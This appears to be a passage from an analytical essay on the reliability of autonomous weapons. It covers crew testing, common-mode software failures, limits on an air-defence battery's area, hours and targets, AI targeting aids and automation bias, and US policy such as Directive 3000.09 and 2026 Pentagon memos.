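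An armed force could test its own crews under more realistic conditions. To show with 95 percent confidence that they act on no more than 2.5 percent of false missile reports, it would need to present about 120 such reports in a simulator and see no mistaken launches. It would have to mix these with many reports of genuine attacks, or the crews would learn to expect false ones. If one report in fifty were false, the test would need about 6,000 reports. That is a large programme of exercises, but dozens of crews could share it, with about a hundred reports each.

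## Weapons that leave less to the operator

If training cannot make crews reliable enough, designers could give them less to do. Scharre defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets on its own once someone has activated it. A Patriot in automatic mode does this while its crew watches. A fully autonomous weapon would do it with nobody able to step in during the attack.

The case for such weapons is strong in some respects. A computer does not get tired or panic when a missile seems to be approaching. It would not mistake a distance for a height, as someone on the Vincennes may have done. Engineers can correct a fault on every weapon of the same type, whereas an army has to train each new crew from the beginning.

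An enemy can also fire so many rockets and missiles at once that a crew has no time to approve each interception. In 2016 Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences that could fire automatically for this reason. He compares the problem with chess, in which a person and a computer playing as a team could then beat either one alone if they had time to think. With only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and sometimes introduced mistakes. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute. The comparison is imperfect because chess players can see the whole board and know which side each piece is on, while an air-defence crew may not have that information about the aircraft it is tracking.

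An officer in charge of a launcher without a crew could also wait for better evidence before firing, because waiting would risk only a machine. A captain responsible for a ship's crew may feel unable to wait. This advantage disappears if the launcher is protecting a base or a city, because waiting then endangers the people there.

### Damage before anyone regains control

Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one that people control. He is more worried about how much harm a single failure could do, and he argues that testing leaves some faults behind. Programmers typically make 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has in some cases reduced this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but testers cannot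 try every combination of conditions to find the harmful ones. Like Perrow, Scharre concludes that a complex weapon will eventually fail however careful its makers are.

The damage then depends on how soon someone regains control. If a faulty weapon fires r wrong shots a minute and a person needs t minutes to stop it, it will fire about r × t wrong shots, or fewer if it runs out of missiles first. If a launcher with 16 missiles fires one every ten seconds, a crew that stops it after 30 seconds loses three missiles, but after two minutes and 40 seconds the launcher is empty. On the night the Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. In semi-automatic mode, someone must authorise each shot, so anyone who sees the first go wrong can refuse to authorise the second.

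Scharre points out that weapons sharing the same software can fail together. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line, because tests had not revealed how the software would react to it. People vary more, so their mistakes are less likely to coincide. Suppose each of 100 crews independently has a 1 percent chance of wrongly firing on a given day. They will average one mistake a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in a million. If 100 identical machines share a fault that has a 1 percent chance each day of making them all wrongly fire, they will also average one mistake a day, but the mistakes will come 100 at a time, on three or four days a year. Scharre calls such an event mass fratricide.

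He probably overstates how much crews differ from one another. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust the same computer, and an internal Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews with the same training and displays tend to make the same mistakes, though not as uniformly as copies of a program do.

Enemies add to the danger by looking for faults. They may break into the software, send it false data, or learn how it reacts and exploit that. Scharre's civilian example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a leading American share index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes. Analysts disagreed about the cause, but trading programs at least made the fall worse, and prosecutors later accused a trader of using them to manipulate the market. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically if prices drop too quickly, but no regulator can halt a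 battle in the same way.

People failed to prevent either Patriot shootdown in 2003, but Scharre argues that they prevented more. A Patriot that nobody could halt might have repeated the Tornado mistake whenever another aircraft met the same conditions. That is plausible, but much of the credit belongs to commanders, who put the launchers on standby after the first shootdown and restricted firing after the second. They could have given similar orders about a fully autonomous battery between engagements. His argument is therefore more convincing for a fault that causes several shots within minutes, or for a weapon that commanders cannot contact.

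In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas extended normal accident theory to AI in general. He was concerned with technologies that spread quickly or have to work in competitive conditions, because they can upset rules that used to keep a field stable. Regulators must then balance caution against performance while they are still learning what is safe. Competition makes this harder for weapons than for power plants. A regulator can close a nuclear plant during an investigation, but an armed force that withdraws its missile defence during a war may be attacked before the investigation ends. Critics had already objected that Perrow classified entire industries. AI is an even broader category, so classifying a weapon as AI is little help in judging how likely it is to fail.

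### Limits on area, time and target

The risk from a weapon depends on how freely it can move as well as on whether a person approves its targets. Scharre compares two weapons that destroy radars, the HARM missile and the Harpy drone. A pilot fires the HARM at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, which crashes into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same sensor and the same fault, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target, and its operators might be unable to recall it. Each can destroy only one radar, whereas a reusable drone could keep attacking until it had used all its missiles.

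Commanders can limit an air-defence battery in the same way. In an example with invented figures, a battery near an airfield has a reach of 40 kilometres, with an average of eight friendly or civilian aircraft spread evenly over that area. Without limits, it wrongly fires once for every million minutes that aircraft spend within its reach. A limited version covers only 10 kilometres, operates for the two hours a day when commanders most expect an attack, and fires only at objects on the steep path of a rocket or shell. This last rule makes a mistake ten times rarer for each minute an aircraft spends within reach.

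| | No limits | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| Radius covered | 40 km | 10 km |
| Hours of automatic fire per day | 24 | 2 |
| Permitted targets | Anything the computer classifies as hostile | Objects on the path of a rocket or shell |
| Friendly or civilian aircraft within reach, on average | 8 | 0.5 |
| Minutes of exposure per day, all aircraft together | 11,520 | 60 |
| Average time between mistaken shots | 87 days | About 457 years |

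The smaller circle has a sixteenth of the area, and two hours is a twelfth of a day. Together with the rule about targets, these limits make mistakes 1,920 times rarer. With equally skilled operators, a force with 100 such batteries would average one mistaken shot every 21 hours without the limits and one every four and a half years with them.

The limits also weaken the defence. A rocket travelling at 500 metres a second takes 80 seconds to cross 40 kilometres but only 20 to cross ten, so the limited battery might have time for only one attempt to intercept it. The battery would not fire at cruise missiles. It also would not fire automatically outside the chosen hours, and if commanders therefore left it on all day, the average time between mistakes would fall to 38 years. Enemies who learned the hours or the permitted targets could plan around them, because the predictability that makes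 a weapon easier to supervise also makes it easier to deceive.

The American C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, combines automatic limits with a human check. Its computer marks a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. The operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Scharre considers this close to ideal, because the computer tracks aircraft more precisely than people can and the operator can react to something unexpected.

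However, the two checks can make up for each other's failures only if they use different information. If the radar loses an aircraft, the computer will not mark a sector around it, and the operator's screen may also show empty sky. The Gettysburg's crew may have had this problem when one software fault blocked three sources of identification. A direct line from the C-RAM operator to the airfield's control tower would be a more independent check than another screen.

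### Who makes the mistakes instead

Limits prevent mistakes only if someone sets them correctly. Designers decide which flight paths count as a rocket's, and testers choose the test conditions. A planner draws the protected area, and a commander decides when to turn on automatic fire. A mistake by any of them could cause a shootdown even if the operator did nothing wrong. The people who set the Patriot's missile criteria and those who planned the British Tornado's return route had endangered the aircraft before it took off.

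Moving decisions from the operator to a designer or planner has an advantage, because designers and planners usually have days or months and can ask a colleague to check their work. But they cannot see the situation in which the weapon will fire. Someone launching a HARM can consider whether the target radar stands among houses, while someone launching a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable. One planner's mistake can also affect every weapon that uses the same settings.

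Designers must decide what a remotely supervised weapon should do if it loses radio contact. In Scharre's terms, a "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved, a "fail-dangerous" one may also defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may look for new targets. Iran had a fail-safe rule that the Tor-M1 operator must not fire without reaching the coordination centre, but the vehicle did not enforce it.

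Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that they will not be reliable enough to avoid attacking the wrong people. Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, replies that nobody can usefully judge a weapon's reliability apart from its task, its user and the institution around it. He thinks critics should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones. The Gettysburg case supports his view, since other ships had the same IFF problem but only the Gettysburg's crew is known to have shot down a friendly jet.

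Wood's argument doesn't fully answer Scharre's. An institution could make fewer mistakes on average with autonomous weapons and still face a small chance of a disaster in which the weapons all fail together. A well-trained unit also cannot correct a weapon it cannot contact. Wood's approach makes approval more demanding too, because a successful trial with an expert crew is weak evidence about how a tired crew will perform with a weapon it has just received.

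That is a problem for recent American policy on anti-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order the US defence secretary signed on 28 September 2026. Under the order, the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and they must accept relevant test results from one another. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon.

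This is reasonable because soldiers may die while officials repeat a test that someone else has already done. But if Wood is right, a different unit with different training can itself be a material change. The order partly accounts for this, since it does not count a delivered system as a success until people have the training and permission to use it safely.

In an October 2026 report, government auditors at the GAO examined how developers handle such risks. They surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone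 would continuously monitor the system after its release. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The unfilled posts are clearer evidence of a weakness. The Pentagon has few people to check the work of designers and testers, and those checks matter more if designers and testers take over decisions from operators.

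Responsibility has not moved in the same way. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that it lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official is right that software cannot be held responsible, but leaves out the people who wrote and approved it. An operator who could do little except watch would fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone much better than the captain of the Gettysburg does. The order on counter-drone weapons requires a signed explanation from anyone who rejects a request. A similar record of who approved each weapon, and based on which tests, would help investigators look beyond the operator.

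### AI targeting aids

An AI targeting aid suggests what to attack and leaves the decision to a person, who may still approve its suggestions out of automation bias. The think tank CSIS argues that the United States should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for a new official definition that reflects this. The proposal makes sense because a mistake can occur well before anyone launches a weapon.

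During an attack in Serbia on 17 April 1999, a weapons officer corrected a mistake of this kind. Scharre recounts that an air operations centre gave the crews of two American F-15Es the coordinates of a mobile radar. The officer was steering a bomb by its camera when, about 12 seconds before impact, the outline of a church appeared. With three seconds left, he steered the bomb into an empty field. He could correct the mistake because he saw the place itself and not just a symbol for it, and because failing to hit a radar endangered his own side much less than failing to stop an incoming missile would. People could not make such corrections if a targeting aid produced suggestions faster than they could look at them.

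American planners expect targeting to become faster. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes a person starting each action at present, and future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move control from in-the-loop to on-the-loop, although the doctrine also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official replied that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both accounts can be true, because the passage about AI initiating actions describes future systems.

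Israeli soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* distrusted such aids, which suggests that over-reliance on them is not inevitable. But the experiment can't show how soldiers behave after months with an aid that is usually right.

It is uncertain whether any official inquiry has attributed a wrong strike to an operator's reliance on an AI targeting aid. The Army's criticism of the Patriot crews is a close parallel, but their air-defence computer applied fixed criteria. Some weeks before the doctrine changed, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. Opening an investigation is not evidence that software helped to choose the target. If the crew or planners did use an aid, the useful findings would be what it showed them, how long they examined it, and how often they had rejected its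 earlier suggestions.

### Giving up weapons or reviewing them

Perrow would begin by asking whether a force should have the weapon at all. Scharre reports that Perrow recommended weighing a system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives. For systems too complex and tightly coupled to be made safe enough, Perrow thought society must "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them".

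Perrow's test gives different answers for different weapons. A ship's missile defence can kill hundreds of people if it hits an airliner, but the ship's crew may have no other protection, so limits make more sense than a ban. A fully autonomous drone that patrols near a rival's forces during a crisis could start a war that neither government wanted. Scharre thinks someone in a nearby aircraft could often approve the drone's targets over a short-range radio link that is hard to jam. Because that alternative exists, Perrow's test would rule out the fully autonomous drone. Scharre also considers the military value of fully autonomous weapons that hunt people "questionable, at best", because attackers on foot move slowly enough for a person to decide whether to fire.

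However, a rival can make restraint a worse option. The new targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and private organisations want international rules or a ban. An agreement would make restraint less of a disadvantage, but it would be hard to verify because a launcher that waits for approval can look exactly like one that does not.

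The United States instead relies on a process set out in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012. The directive requires testing, training, controls that operators can understand, and review by senior officials for some autonomous weapons. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its aim as "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to "unintended engagements". The 2012 text defines these as uses of force that harm people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets of U.S. military operations".

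The definition clearly covers the F/A-18 that a Patriot destroyed in 2003, because nobody had chosen that aircraft as a target. It less clearly covers the Gettysburg incident, in which the captain meant to destroy the object on his screen but misidentified it. A policy that counted only machine failures would miss many of the mistakes that arise from how a crew and its machine interact. The directive avoids this by including human error and poor human-machine interaction among the causes of failure.

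The Pentagon replaced the 2012 version of the directive on 25 January 2023. The new version added a working group to support the senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It did not ban any particular weapon, and Breaking Defense quoted a description of it as "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed and called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

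In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. While the update was pending, Just Security argued for tighter definitions because people were confusing semi-autonomous weapons with operator-supervised ones. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. However, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public, and it may have done the same here.

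Senior review is hard to evaluate. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to require it, or officials had granted waivers, which the directive permits in cases of "urgent military need". By contrast, the Navy's SUBSAFE programme has certified submarines for decades and can be judged by its record of losses. Scharre doubted that anyone could apply standards as strict as SUBSAFE's to every autonomous weapon across many armed forces.

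Testing alone also cannot establish whether a weapon is safe enough. In Scharre's example, tests show that a weapon is 99.99 percent safe in each encounter with friendly forces. Over the 2.46 million possible observations of friendly aircraft in the 2003 war, it would still make about 246 mistakes. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many of the weapons a force plans to use, where and for how long, as well as how one performed in a trial.

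Those numbers may soon grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants a new headquarters for drones and robotic weapons to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective" unmanned forces quickly, which is likely to mean many copies of the same software. The memo also requires the armed services to create career fields for robotics. If people can stay in these fields for years, they could develop some of the expertise that Hawley found missing in Patriot crews.
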